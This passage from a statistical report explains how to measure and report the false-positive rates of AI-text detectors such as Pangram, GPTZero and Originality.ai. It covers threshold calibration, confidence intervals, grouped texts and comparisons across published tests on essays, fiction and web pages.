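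A higher threshold also lets more AI-written text through, so *RAID* compares detectors by setting each one's threshold to flag 5% of the human texts and measuring how much AI-written text it catches. Some detectors cannot reach low false-positive rates. ZeroGPT's never fell below 16.9%, probably because it gives its highest score to about that share of the human texts, and no threshold can separate texts with equal scores.

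Moving the threshold a little may only slightly change how many texts the leading commercial classifiers flag. Karr and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 on abstracts from 2023 to 2025, some of which may contain AI writing, and few abstracts scored between the two. Pangram flagged 15.8% of the abstracts at 0.4 and 14.9% at 0.6, while GPTZero flagged 10.1% and 8.6%.

### Setting a threshold on an archive

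Where a detector reports its scores, an institution can use its archive to choose the threshold. It needs two sets of texts, because the texts that fixed the threshold cannot also test it. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives a simple rule for choosing it. Suppose a university has 4,000 old essays and will tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.5%:

1. Split the essays at random into two halves, one for calibration (setting the threshold) and one for testing. Keep all the essays by one student in the same half, since they may share features that the detector reacts to.
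2. Score the 2,000 calibration essays and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take 0.5% of 2,000, which is 10, and set the threshold at the 1,990th score. At most ten calibration essays score above it.
4. Apply this threshold to the other 2,000 essays, and report the share that the detector flags.

The rule guarantees a false-positive rate of 0.5% or less in the calibration half, so only the fourth step measures how often the detector wrongly flags human writing. Its result may well differ from the target.

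*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly stricter rule from conformal prediction, a statistical method. If a new human essay comes from the same source as the 2,000 calibration essays, it is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking. In 11 of those places it scores above the old threshold, the 1,990th score, so it has a 0.55% chance of being flagged. Setting the threshold at the 1,991st score leaves 10 places, or just under 0.5%. By the same reasoning, a university needs at least 999 calibration essays before it can promise a false positive rate of 0.1%. The promise holds on average over many possible archives, so one unlucky archive can still produce a threshold that is too low.

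Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) show in *NormDetect* how far a detector's false-positive rate can be from its target. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of 3,000 human texts from *RAID*, so the three highest-scoring texts determined it. They then ran the detectors on 7,521 other human texts, where a rate of 0.1% would give seven or eight flags. Binoculars flagged 7, Fast-DetectGPT 21 and Luminol-AIDetect 26. Some of the excess may be chance, because so few texts determined each threshold.

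A detector with an acceptable overall rate can also have a bad one for a particular kind of text. The confidence limits that Cui and colleagues report imply that 8 of Fast-DetectGPT's 21 flags were on a single kind. They had tested 1,000 texts of that kind, so the rate was 0.8%, eight times the target. Zhu and colleagues found that longer texts tended to get more machine-like scores, so with a single threshold, most of the false positives would fall on people who write at length. They solve this by setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

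The form of the text matters too. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) studied detection in mathematical papers, which a detector might receive as the authors' source code, as text extracted from a PDF or as an image of the page. It used a separate calibration set for each form, each with about 350,000 human passages from 2018 to 2020, and tested on papers from 2021.

They also found that a maker's default threshold can be too strict for a particular kind of text. On extracted PDF text, Pangram 4's own labels caught 32.4% of the proofs written by the strongest AI models. With the threshold reset to flag 0.1% of human passages, it caught 65.6%. The researchers chose this threshold on the same 3,000 human passages they used for the test, so the 0.1% is a target, not a measured rate.

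### Labels in the admissions essays

Most users of commercial detectors see only labels, so their main decision is which labels count as a flag. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPTZero* that a single percentage can confuse how sure the detector is with how much of the text AI wrote, and that their "mixed" label separates the two. GPTZero estimates a probability for each of its three labels and reports the most likely one. GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?* describes that label's probability as the chance that it is correct on similar documents. This chance depends on what share of those documents are AI-written, so a probability of 90% does not mean a false-positive rate of 10%.

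The admissions study shows what each choice of label costs. Isley and colleagues had 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. They ran GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1, and calculated the false-positive rates both per essay and per applicant, counting an applicant as flagged if at least one essay was. In each cell below, the three figures are for the control cycles of 2020, 2021 and 2022:

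| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 0.7%, 0.5%, 1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.4% | 1.7%, 1.3%, 1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.8%, 0.6%, 1.0% | 4.0%, 2.9%, 4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4%, 1.0%, 1.6% | 6.4%, 4.7%, 6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5% |
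| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4%, 1.6%, 2.8% | 6.3%, 7.2%, 11.9% |

Counting "mixed" results as flags raises the rates far more than accepting lower confidence does. Pangram's own figures for human essays follow the same pattern. According to The Decoder, version 3.0 labelled about one in 15,000 fully AI-generated, one in 7,500 moderately AI-assisted and one in 700 slightly AI-assisted. Treating all three labels as flags gives a rate of 0.16%, about 25 times the rate for the strictest label.

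Isley and colleagues wanted to estimate how many applicants used AI, so they chose detector settings by the share of applicants wrongly flagged. They kept only the two settings that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average over the three control cycles, which were GPTZero's "AI" with high confidence (0.8%) and Pangram's "AI" (0.3%). They found no evidence that international applicants were wrongly flagged more often. Choosing a strict setting lowered the estimate of AI use. In 2025, GPTZero's strictest setting flagged 56.1% of applicants, while its loosest flagged 75.6%.

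They chose these settings using the same essays that supply the 0.8% and 0.3%. This probably makes little difference, since the rejected settings were much worse. But if they had chosen using the 2020 and 2021 essays and kept 2022 for the test, GPTZero's strictest setting would have passed with rates of 0.7% and 0.5%, then wrongly flagged 1.4% of the 2022 applicants. The standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so the true rate could still be below 1%, but a university with a firm limit of 1% would want to know this.

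The rates rose in 2022 under every setting, and the rise is too large to be chance when Pangram's "AI" and "mixed" labels both count as flags. Some applicants may have used tools based on GPT-3, in which case some of the "mixed" labels were correct. The applicant pool may also have changed, because the program did not require standardised test scores in 2020 and 2021. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right. A tester who averages several years should therefore also publish each year's rate.

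### Cleaning the text

When Isley and colleagues converted the essay files, the software left formatting marks in the text, and some essays still had the applicant's details or the essay question attached. They used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to reproduce each essay without these extras. Because the model might reword sentences while copying them, they compared each copy with the original character by character, had the model list any suspicious changes, and checked about 1,200 cases by hand.

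Cleaning changed the labels of 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of these went from AI to non-AI. Isley and colleagues don't say how many of the 865 were written before ChatGPT and would therefore have been false positives. Their published standard errors imply just under 4,000 applicants in the control cycles, and GPTZero's strictest setting flagged only a few dozen of those applicants' essays. If 50 of the 865 came from those cycles, the false positive rate would have been more than twice as high on the uncleaned essays as on the cleaned ones.

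Formatting can affect a verdict because detectors pick up quirks of their training data, as Pangram's early model did with mangled spellings. Adam and colleagues describe a collection of scientific papers in which the human text was all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI text was formatted normally. A classifier trained on it could learn to treat normal formatting as a sign of AI. GPTZero's makers look for such differences before training, and the detector removes extra spaces before it scores a text.

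*Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) advises users to remove instructions, headers and footers, and recommends plain text or Word files because Pangram's PDF reader can make errors. It also warns that bullet lists, tables of contents and reference sections are more likely to cause false positives. Some of these limits remain in Pangram 4.1. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the 4.1 documentation excludes reference sections from the text the detector is meant for and warns about PDF extraction errors.

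Archived essays should get the same cleaning that new essays will get. If teachers will upload PDFs with the question at the top and the bibliography at the end, a false-positive rate measured on carefully cleaned text will be too low for them. If the detector wrongly flags raw essays much more often than cleaned ones, the tester has a good reason to ask teachers to clean essays before uploading them.

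### From essays to people

A student who submits many essays has many chances to be wrongly flagged. Suppose the detector wrongly flags each human essay with probability p, and each result is independent of the others. One essay passes with probability 1 − p, and k essays all pass with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At a false positive rate of 0.1% per essay, a student who writes 40 essays during a degree has a 3.9% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. At 1%, the chance is 33%.

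The admissions data provide a check on the formula. In 2022, Pangram labelled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "mixed". With five essays per applicant, the formula predicts that 13.2% of applicants would have at least one flagged essay, and the actual figure was 11.9%. For 2020, it predicts 6.8%, and the actual figure was 6.3%. The predictions are slightly too high because some applicants had two or more flagged essays, which happens more often when one person's essays share whatever the detector reacts to.

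Independence can fail much more badly than this. If 5% of students write in a style that the detector flags one time in five, and it never flags anyone else, the average false positive rate is 1% per essay. The formula predicts that 33% of students will get at least one false positive over 40 essays, but only the 5% can get one, and nearly all of them will, about eight times each on average. A teacher would be wrong to take a student's third flag as strong confirmation of the first two, because all three might come from the same writing habit.

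Essays that answer the same question or follow the same template may also be flagged together, and submitting the same essay twice gives no new evidence. Even if flags are not independent, the rate per person must lie between p and k × p, which is 2.8% to 14% for the 2022 applicants. The tester can avoid this uncertainty by recording who wrote each text and counting the people flagged, as Isley and colleagues did.

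The same calculation applies to windows within a document. If one flagged window is enough to flag the whole document, longer documents are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the detector wrongly flags one window in 10,000 and errors are independent, a document with 20 windows has about a 0.2% chance of being wrongly flagged. Averaging over the windows has the opposite effect, because one odd passage hardly changes the average for a long document. Adam and colleagues list the average, the median and the maximum as possible ways to combine GPTZero's windows, but do not say which one the product uses.

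### What to publish with a rate

For other people to use a false-positive rate, the tester should publish:

- The detector's exact version, the date of the run and the way the tester ran it. Epoch AI names Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's model of 11 May 2026 and Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2, and explains that it ran the first two through their programming interfaces and the third through a web page.
- The threshold or label that counted as a flag, including what happened to "mixed", "AI-assisted" and low-confidence results.
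- Which texts the tester used to choose that setting, and the rate on texts that played no part in the choice.
- The length of the texts, the size of the windows if the maker discloses it, and the rule for turning flagged windows into a flagged document.
- The number of texts that the detector could not score. Pangram 3.1 needs at least 75 words, so an archive of short forum posts could lose many of its texts.
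- The file format, the software that extracted the text, and everything that the tester removed before scoring.
- The number of texts and the number of people, with the flags counted for each.
- The counts for each year and kind of text, so that a reader can pick out the ones that resemble their own.
- The detector's full output, if the writers' privacy allows it. Pangram returns its version number with every result, along with a label, a score and a confidence level for each window, so others could recalculate the rate for a different label or threshold without paying for a new run.

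## Working out the rate and its uncertainty

When Epoch AI ran Originality.ai on 495 human passages, the detector flagged 19, so its estimated false-positive rate is 19/495, or 3.8%. Another 495 passages of the same kind could easily have produced 14 flags or 25. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. At the usual 95% level, the method should produce intervals that contain the true rate for 95 archives out of 100.

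### Three kinds of interval

The textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated rate and n the number of texts. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate. This formula works badly for rare events. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 texts but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one flag, about 15% of the total, whose interval just reaches 0.5% at 591 texts but falls just short at 592. With no flags, the interval has zero width, as if the rate were known exactly.

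The Wilson interval goes through the possible true rates and asks whether the actual count lies within 1.96 standard errors of what each one predicts. A true rate of 1% predicts about 5 flags in 495 texts, give or take 2, so 19 flags rule it out. A rate of 5% predicts about 25, give or take 5, so it stays in. For X flags in n texts, the ends of the interval are

(X + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(X(n − X)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84).

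The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, calculates the probabilities directly. It excludes any rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low. Here are all three intervals for four results. The second result is Pangram 4's count on old web pages, and the last is for a control sample from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

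| Flags | Estimate | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 495 | 3.8% | 2.1% to 5.5% | 2.5% to 5.9% | 2.3% to 5.9% |
| 2 of 20,100 | 0.010% | −0.004% to 0.024% | 0.003% to 0.036% | 0.001% to 0.036% |
| 0 of 495 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.77% | 0% to 0.74% |
| 0 of 159 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 2.3% |

Two errors in 20,100 pages are much better evidence of a low rate than no errors in 495 passages.

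Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it is often wider than a 95% interval needs to be, and they prefer Wilson's interval or a similar one. For a detector, the upper end matters most because it is the highest false-positive rate that is plausible given the count. The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, which is a good reason to accept some extra width when students may face accusations.

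### When the detector flags nothing

If the true rate is p and the texts are independent, the chance of no flags in n texts is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, so it equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small drug trials in which no patient came to harm. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations without a complication.

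By the rule of three, the upper limit for 0 of 159 is 3/159, or 1.9%, and for 0 of 495 it is 0.6%. These are lower than the table's figures because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error above the limit, while most software splits the risk between the two ends, even though a rate cannot be below zero. GraphPad's *the meaning of 95 confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that its "95%" interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence when the count is zero. The upper limit of that interval is about 3.7/n.

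Allaham and Diakopoulos reported a "zero false positive rate" after their two detectors flagged none of 200 human texts from *RAID*. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a university that scans 10,000 human essays a year would wrongly flag 150.

The opposite mistake is to treat the upper limit as the likely rate. A Bayesian analysis, which starts with assumptions about which rates are plausible and updates them with the count, can give a best estimate as well as a limit. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, 0 flags in 495 texts gives an average estimate of 1/497, or 0.2%. That assumption is odd for a commercial detector, since nobody expects one to flag 90% of human writing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) extends the method to assumptions based on existing knowledge,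 which here could include earlier tests of the same detector.

### How many texts a claim needs

The same formula gives the size of archive that a claim requires. Carter and Woolson use it to plan trials: if seven patients take a protective drug and none loses hearing, they can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%. For a false-positive rate and 95% confidence, the approximate numbers of independent texts are:

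| Claim | No flags | One flag | Two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| Under 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

The first column is the bare minimum, and a good detector can easily fail on it. A detector with a true rate of 0.5%, half the claimed maximum, has only a 22% chance of producing no flags in 300 essays. With 2,000 essays, up to 12 flags would still support "under 1%", and this detector would produce 12 or fewer about four times in five.

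### Texts that come in groups

All of these calculations assume that the texts are independent, but texts by one author may share the features that trigger the detector. Epoch AI used 495 passages, five from each of 99 authors, and notes that they are "not fully independent".

The design effect measures how much information this costs. For groups of m texts it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if texts by the same author are no more alike in their verdicts than texts by different authors, and 1 if they always get the same verdict. Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the number of independent texts that would be equally informative. With five passages per author and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the 495 passages are worth 275. The upper limit for zero flags rises from 0.6% to 1.1%, and the test no longer supports a claim of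 "under 1%". The Wilson interval for 19 flags widens to between 2.1% and 6.8%.

Nobody knows the right ρ for these passages, but 0.2 is within the range found on a different kind of test, exams given to language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for the models' scores with and without allowing for groups of related questions. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the groups made the standard error about three times as large, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.5. Two other exams imply about 0.3 and 0.1.

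Correlation within groups reduces precision most when the groups are large. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 pages from each of 20 websites and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 201, so the 20,000 pages give about as much precision as 100 independent ones. The same problem affects the scan of 45 old printed books, in which Pangram flagged none of the 8,029 windows of genuine text. If the windows were independent, the result would put the rate below 0.04%. If every window in a book always got the same verdict, it would only show that the rate is below 6.4%. The correct limit is probably much nearer 0.04%, because a flag on one window doesn't mean the rest of the book would be flagged, but ρ can't be estimated from a scan with no flags.

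*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used fewer pages per site, with a median of six across its whole sample. Its statistical model does not account for similarity between pages on the same site, because doing so would have taken too much computing. The researchers expect this to have little effect on their estimates, but the intervals may be too narrow.

With some flags in the data, the tester can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole groups:

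1. Draw 99 authors at random from the 99, allowing repeats, and keep all five passages each time an author comes up.
2. Calculate the false-positive rate in this new sample.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for several paraphrases of one question and describes it as the standard remedy. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

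Resampling cannot measure the uncertainty when the detector flags no passages, because every new sample also has no flags. The tester can count authors instead. If none of 99 authors has a flagged passage, the tester can be 95% confident that the share of authors with a flagged passage is below 3%. The rate per passage cannot be higher than that share, even if each author's passages are very similar.

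### Comparing two detectors

When two detectors judge the same texts, the texts on which they agree give no evidence about which has the higher false-positive rate. McNemar's test uses only the others. On the 20,100 old web pages, Pangram 4 and an open model from the same company gave these results:

| | Open model flags | Open model does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 flags | 0 | 2 |
| Pangram 4 does not flag | 1,593 | 18,505 |

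If the two had equal rates, each of the 1,595 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The split was 1,593 to 2, which rules out equal rates.

Closer results need the calculation. Suppose detector A flags 12 of 3,000 human texts and detector B flags 5 (invented figures). If both flag the same four texts, A alone flags eight and B alone flags one. Nine fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time, which is moderate evidence that A is worse. If the detectors share no flags, the split is 12 to 5, and 17 tosses would split at least that unevenly about 14% of the time. The two rates are the same in both cases, so the comparison also requires the number of texts that both detectors flagged.

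Grouped texts can make this test misleading too. Originality.ai flagged 19 of Epoch AI's passages and Pangram flagged none. If the detectors were equally error-prone and the 19 flags were independent, a split this one-sided would have a probability of about 1 in 260,000. But Epoch AI used five passages per author, so the flags could come from as few as four authors. Counting each author as one independent result, the probability would be 1 in 8. Readers can count the flagged authors in Epoch AI's published data.

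Testing both detectors on the same texts can also make the estimated difference more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons of language models can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can. Miller shows that the gain depends on whether the two systems find the same items difficult. Detectors of different kinds may find different items difficult. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, the open Pangram model and Binoculars flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. For such a pair, using the same texts adds almost no precision.

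### Comparing two groups of writers

McNemar's test does not apply to a comparison between groups, because different people wrote the texts in each group. The tester should report the difference between the two rates and their ratio, each with an interval. For example, a university's archive might have 2,000 essays by native speakers, of which the detector flags 20 (1%), and 100 by second-language writers, of which it flags 3 (3%).

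The difference is 2 percentage points. A good interval for it combines the Wilson intervals of the two groups, which are 0.6% to 1.5% and 1.0% to 8.5%. Its lower end is

0.02 − √((0.030 − 0.010)² + (0.015 − 0.010)²),

or about zero, and the matching sum for the upper end gives 7.5 points. The ratio is 3, and its interval is

3 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/3 − 1/100 + 1/20 − 1/2,000)),

which runs from 0.9 to 9.9. The archive is therefore compatible with equal treatment and also with second-language writers facing nearly ten times the risk. Calling the difference "not statistically significant" would be correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the detector is fair.

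Collecting more essays by native speakers would barely help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 second-language essays. Even if the university knew that the native speakers' rate was exactly 1%, it would need at least four flags among those 100 essays to show by the exact method that the second-language rate was higher. If the true second-language rate were 3%, the chance of four or more flags would be only 35%. With 400 second-language essays, the chance of detecting the same difference rises to about 85%.

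A result of no flags in 100 texts would be no more reassuring, because the upper limit would be 3%. The rule of three also works for any subgroup, using the number of texts in that subgroup. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, gives age and gender groups as examples. If a detector maker reports no errors in 10,000 essays, 100 of them by second-language writers, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.03% for the whole collection but 3% for those writers.

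### Averages and late choices

The overall rate in the university's archive is 23 of 2,100, or 1.1%. If the detector had flagged ten of the second-language essays instead of three, the overall rate would still be only 1.4%. An average over genres can also mislead. Of Originality.ai's 19 false positives, 16 were among the 165 passages of fiction, 2 among the 165 blog passages and 1 among the 165 scientific ones. The overall rate of 3.8% applies only to a collection with equal amounts of the three genres. For a fiction magazine, the expected rate is about 9.7%, with an interval of 6% to 15%.

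An institution that needs a single overall rate should weight each genre's rate by that genre's share of the writing it will scan. For a publisher whose submissions are 60% fiction and 40% blog-style articles, the overall rate is 0.6 × 9.7% + 0.4 × 1.2%, or 6.3%.

Intervals are also valid only if the tester chose the rule for flagging before seeing the results. In the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero's false-positive rate varied about tenfold with the rule, so a tester who tried every rule could pick the rate that best suited their argument, and the interval would not reveal the choice. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* makes the same point about medical tests: choosing a cut-off from the data can make a test look more accurate than it is, particularly in small samples.

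Picking out one genre after seeing the results has a similar effect. Suppose a detector's true rate is 1% on each of ten genres, and the tester has 300 texts of each. There is about a 40% chance that at least one genre will have no flags, and a more than 25% chance that at least one will have seven or more, a rate above 2%. A company could advertise the genre with no flags and a critic could publicise the one with seven, although the detector's true rate is the same for both.

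The danger is greatest when the tester then sets a separate threshold for the chosen group. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in diagnostic accuracy estimates due to data-driven cutoff selection*, note that medical researchers sometimes find an unusual best cut-off in their sample and conclude that certain patients need a different one. A threshold that looks ideal for 100 second-language essays may likewise depend heavily on chance. The tester should write down the detector version, the label, the groups and the comparisons before the run, and use texts the detector has not yet scored to test any pattern found later.

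## False-positive rates on general English prose

On English prose of a few hundred words or more, the leading commercial detectors of 2025 and 2026 usually flag fewer than one human text in a hundred, and often none. Outside researchers and the detectors' makers report similar rates, although outsiders can check only some of the archives used. Rates are higher for very short or formulaic texts, and one commercial detector has had high rates on some fiction. Several free detectors have much higher rates than the leading commercial ones.

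### Tests by outside researchers

Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Half are excerpts from novels published before 2000. The rest are 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. The passages come from six public datasets, and the researchers published their code and logs, so anyone can repeat the test. But detector makers could have trained on the same datasets.

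The dates come from the datasets and are not always right. One news article in the appendix is dated 2014 but discusses the aftermath of the Dakota Access Pipeline protests of 2016 and 2017. The article still predates 2020, so the error does not matter here.

At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, and GPTZero flagged 0.7% (about 14 passages). The fourth detector, an open one that OpenAI released in 2019, flagged 95%. At a threshold of 0.1, Pangram flagged two passages. GPTZero's rate was the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 because it scored nearly every human passage close to 0 or 1.

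GPTZero objected that the researchers had used the average of its sentence scores instead of its verdict on the whole document. It ran the same 1,992 texts through its model of 18 December 2025, counted "mixed" and "lightly edited" verdicts as errors too, and found one false positive. The company presumably knows what its own software returns, so the objection is probably right. But the new run also used a newer model, and the benchmark had been public for months, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 14 errors to one comes from using the correct score. GPTZero says it trains on the same kinds of writing but has not explicitly trained on these texts.

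Epoch AI used more recent writing for its 495 passages of about 500 words each. A coding agent picked 99 well-known bloggers, writers of published short fiction, and scientists with papers on arXiv, all with plenty of work from before 2022. The data are in a public repository. Epoch AI removed titles and headings and accepted each detector's default verdict. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages and labeled none "mixed". Originality.ai made all 19 errors, 16 of them on fiction.

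These authors publish for a living or have long practice, and their work is easy to find online. Applicants' private writing is a harder test. On the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero and Pangram at their strictest settings still flagged at most 0.3% in any control year. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, but the university supplied the essays, and outsiders need its permission to repeat the test.

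According to beSpacific's *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating With Big Consequences*, Bloomberg Businessweek used a public records request, which others could repeat, to get a private archive of application essays that Texas A&M University had received in the summer of 2022. In 2024, its reporters ran a random sample of 500 through GPTZero and Copyleaks. The two services wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of the essays, sometimes rating them as almost certainly AI-written. That is five to ten essays, so the true rates could be well below 1% or above 3%.

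### What the makers publish

THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reported that Turnitin had run its detector on 800,000 samples of academic writing from before ChatGPT's release. The company put its document-level false-positive rate at less than 1%, counting only documents in which the detector marked more than 20% of the text as AI writing. If it marked 15% of a human essay, that essay would not count as an error, but a teacher might still question the student. The sample is so large that chance hardly affects the result, but the figure is among the hardest to check, and there are doubts about which texts the company chose and how it counted errors.

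Turnitin also gives a rate of about 4% for sentences, which Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, distinguishes from the document rate in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*. The Hindu quotes Chechitelli explaining that a sentence highlighted as AI-written has a 4% chance of being human. This is the share of highlighted sentences that are human, or one minus the positive predictive value, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of human sentences that are highlighted. For example, if the detector highlights 1,000 sentences, 40 of them human, in a collection that contains 100,000 human sentences (invented figures), the rate is 4% by Turnitin's definition, but the false-positive rate is 0.04%.

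Turnitin declined to let reporters test its service, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*. Adam and Cui, in *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, complain that Turnitin limits access to educators and that Copyleaks blocked their company's account. A university with a Turnitin licence could still test the detector on its own pre-chatbot coursework.

Pangram publishes false-positive rates for 22 kinds of writing. In March 2025, Emi reported 0.004% for academic essays, 0.001% for news, 0.003% for books and about one in 10,000 overall. Pangram tested on texts it had set aside from public internet collections that predate ChatGPT. The test sets ranged from about 10,000 to 10 million texts, but Emi does not give the size of each, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals. Outsiders also cannot tell which texts the company held back from training.

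The admissions essays suggest that 0.004% is too low for some student writing. In the 2022 cycle, Pangram 3.1 wrongly labelled about four of roughly 4,200 essays (0.1%) "AI". At a rate of 0.004%, there would be less than a 20% chance of even one false positive. The 0.004% rate came from a different version, and a few applicants might have used GPT-3, but personal statements may be harder for Pangram to classify than the academic essays it collected online.

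GPTZero's benchmark uses 1,000 human texts of each kind, which the company takes from its own database after trying to exclude anything it trained on. The academic peer reviews are ICLR reviews and replies from before 2022. On these, Adam and Cui report one false positive for GPTZero 4.3b, three for Pangram 3.2 and 53 for Originality.ai's "lite" model, counting a "mixed" verdict as an error. These texts and the detectors' verdicts are public. For essays, creative writing and product reviews, the company gives no cut-off date and shares the texts only with researchers who ask. GPTZero's average over the four kinds was 0.08% and Pangram's was 0.10%, a difference of one text.

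Winston AI's *False Positive Rates & Human-Writing Accuracy* reports on two of the company's models. The older one, Luka, wrongly flagged 0.50% of 5,000 human texts from before 2021. The newer one, Curia, had a false-positive rate of 0.03% in a test on 10,000 English samples, some human and some AI-written. The page doesn't give the number of human samples, but a rate of 0.03% on fewer than 10,000 texts means one to three errors. It says Curia's human texts came from "reputable sources", which is too vague for anyone to repeat the test.

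Detector makers also test their rivals, and the results tend to favour the company doing the testing. Emi ran GPTZero on human texts that Pangram's staff had collected by hand and reported a false-positive rate of 2.01%, twice what GPTZero claimed at the time. GPTZero's later benchmark ranked GPTZero slightly ahead of Pangram. Both results could be accurate for the texts and detector versions tested.

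### The results side by side

The 95% intervals in this table are exact and treat every text as independent. They are somewhat too narrow for Epoch AI and the admissions essays, because each person wrote several texts. For the admissions essays, the number of texts is an estimate from the published standard errors, and the rate is for 2022, the highest of the three years.

| Source | Detector and version | Archive | Cut-off | Texts | Rate | Interval |
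|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram, May 2025 | Six genres, half of it novels | 2020 | 1,992 | 0% | 0% to 0.19% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero, API version 2 | Same | 2020 | 1,992 | 0.7% | 0.4% to 1.2% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Originality.ai Turbo | Same | 2020 | About 1,800 scored | 0.1% | 0.01% to 0.4% |
| Jabarian and Imas | OpenAI's open detector, 2019 | Same | 2020 | 1,992 | 95% | 94% to 96% |
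| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | Blogs, fiction, science | 2022 | 495 | 0% | 0% to 0.74% |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero, 11 May 2026 | Same | 2022 | 495 | 0% | 0% to 0.74% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 | Same | 2022 | 495 | 3.8% | 2.3% to 5.9% |
| Isley and colleagues | GPTZero 3.9 | Admissions essays | 1 December 2022 | About 4,200 | 0.3% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Isley and colleagues | Pangram 3.1 | Same | 1 December 2022 | About 4,200 | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.2% |
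| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero | Research abstracts | 2015 | 306 | 0% for each | 0% to 1.2% |
| Businessweek | GPTZero and Copyleaks, 2024 | Application essays | Summer 2022 | 500 | 1% to 2% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| GPTZero (maker) | GPTZero, 18 December 2025 | Jabarian and Imas's texts | 2020 | 1,992 | 0.05% | 0.001% to 0.28% |
| GPTZero (maker) | GPTZero 4.3b | ICLR reviews | 2022 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.6% |
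| GPTZero (rival) | Originality.ai lite-102 | ICLR reviews | 2022 | 1,000 | 5.3% | 4.0% to 6.9% |
| Turnitin (maker) | Turnitin, 2023 | Academic writing | Before ChatGPT | 800,000 | Under 1% | No count given |
| Pangram (maker) | Pangram, March 2025 | Academic essays | Before ChatGPT | Not given | 0.004% | No count given |
| Winston AI (maker) | Luka | 11 kinds of writing | 2021 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
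| Winston AI (maker) | Curia, February 2025 | English texts | Not given | Under 10,000 | 0.03% | No count given |

"API version 2" names GPTZero's interface and does not identify the model behind it. Adam and Cui say the company released 15 models in 2025, so that row describes GPTZero at some point that year and cannot be tied to a particular release.

### Short, formulaic and literary texts

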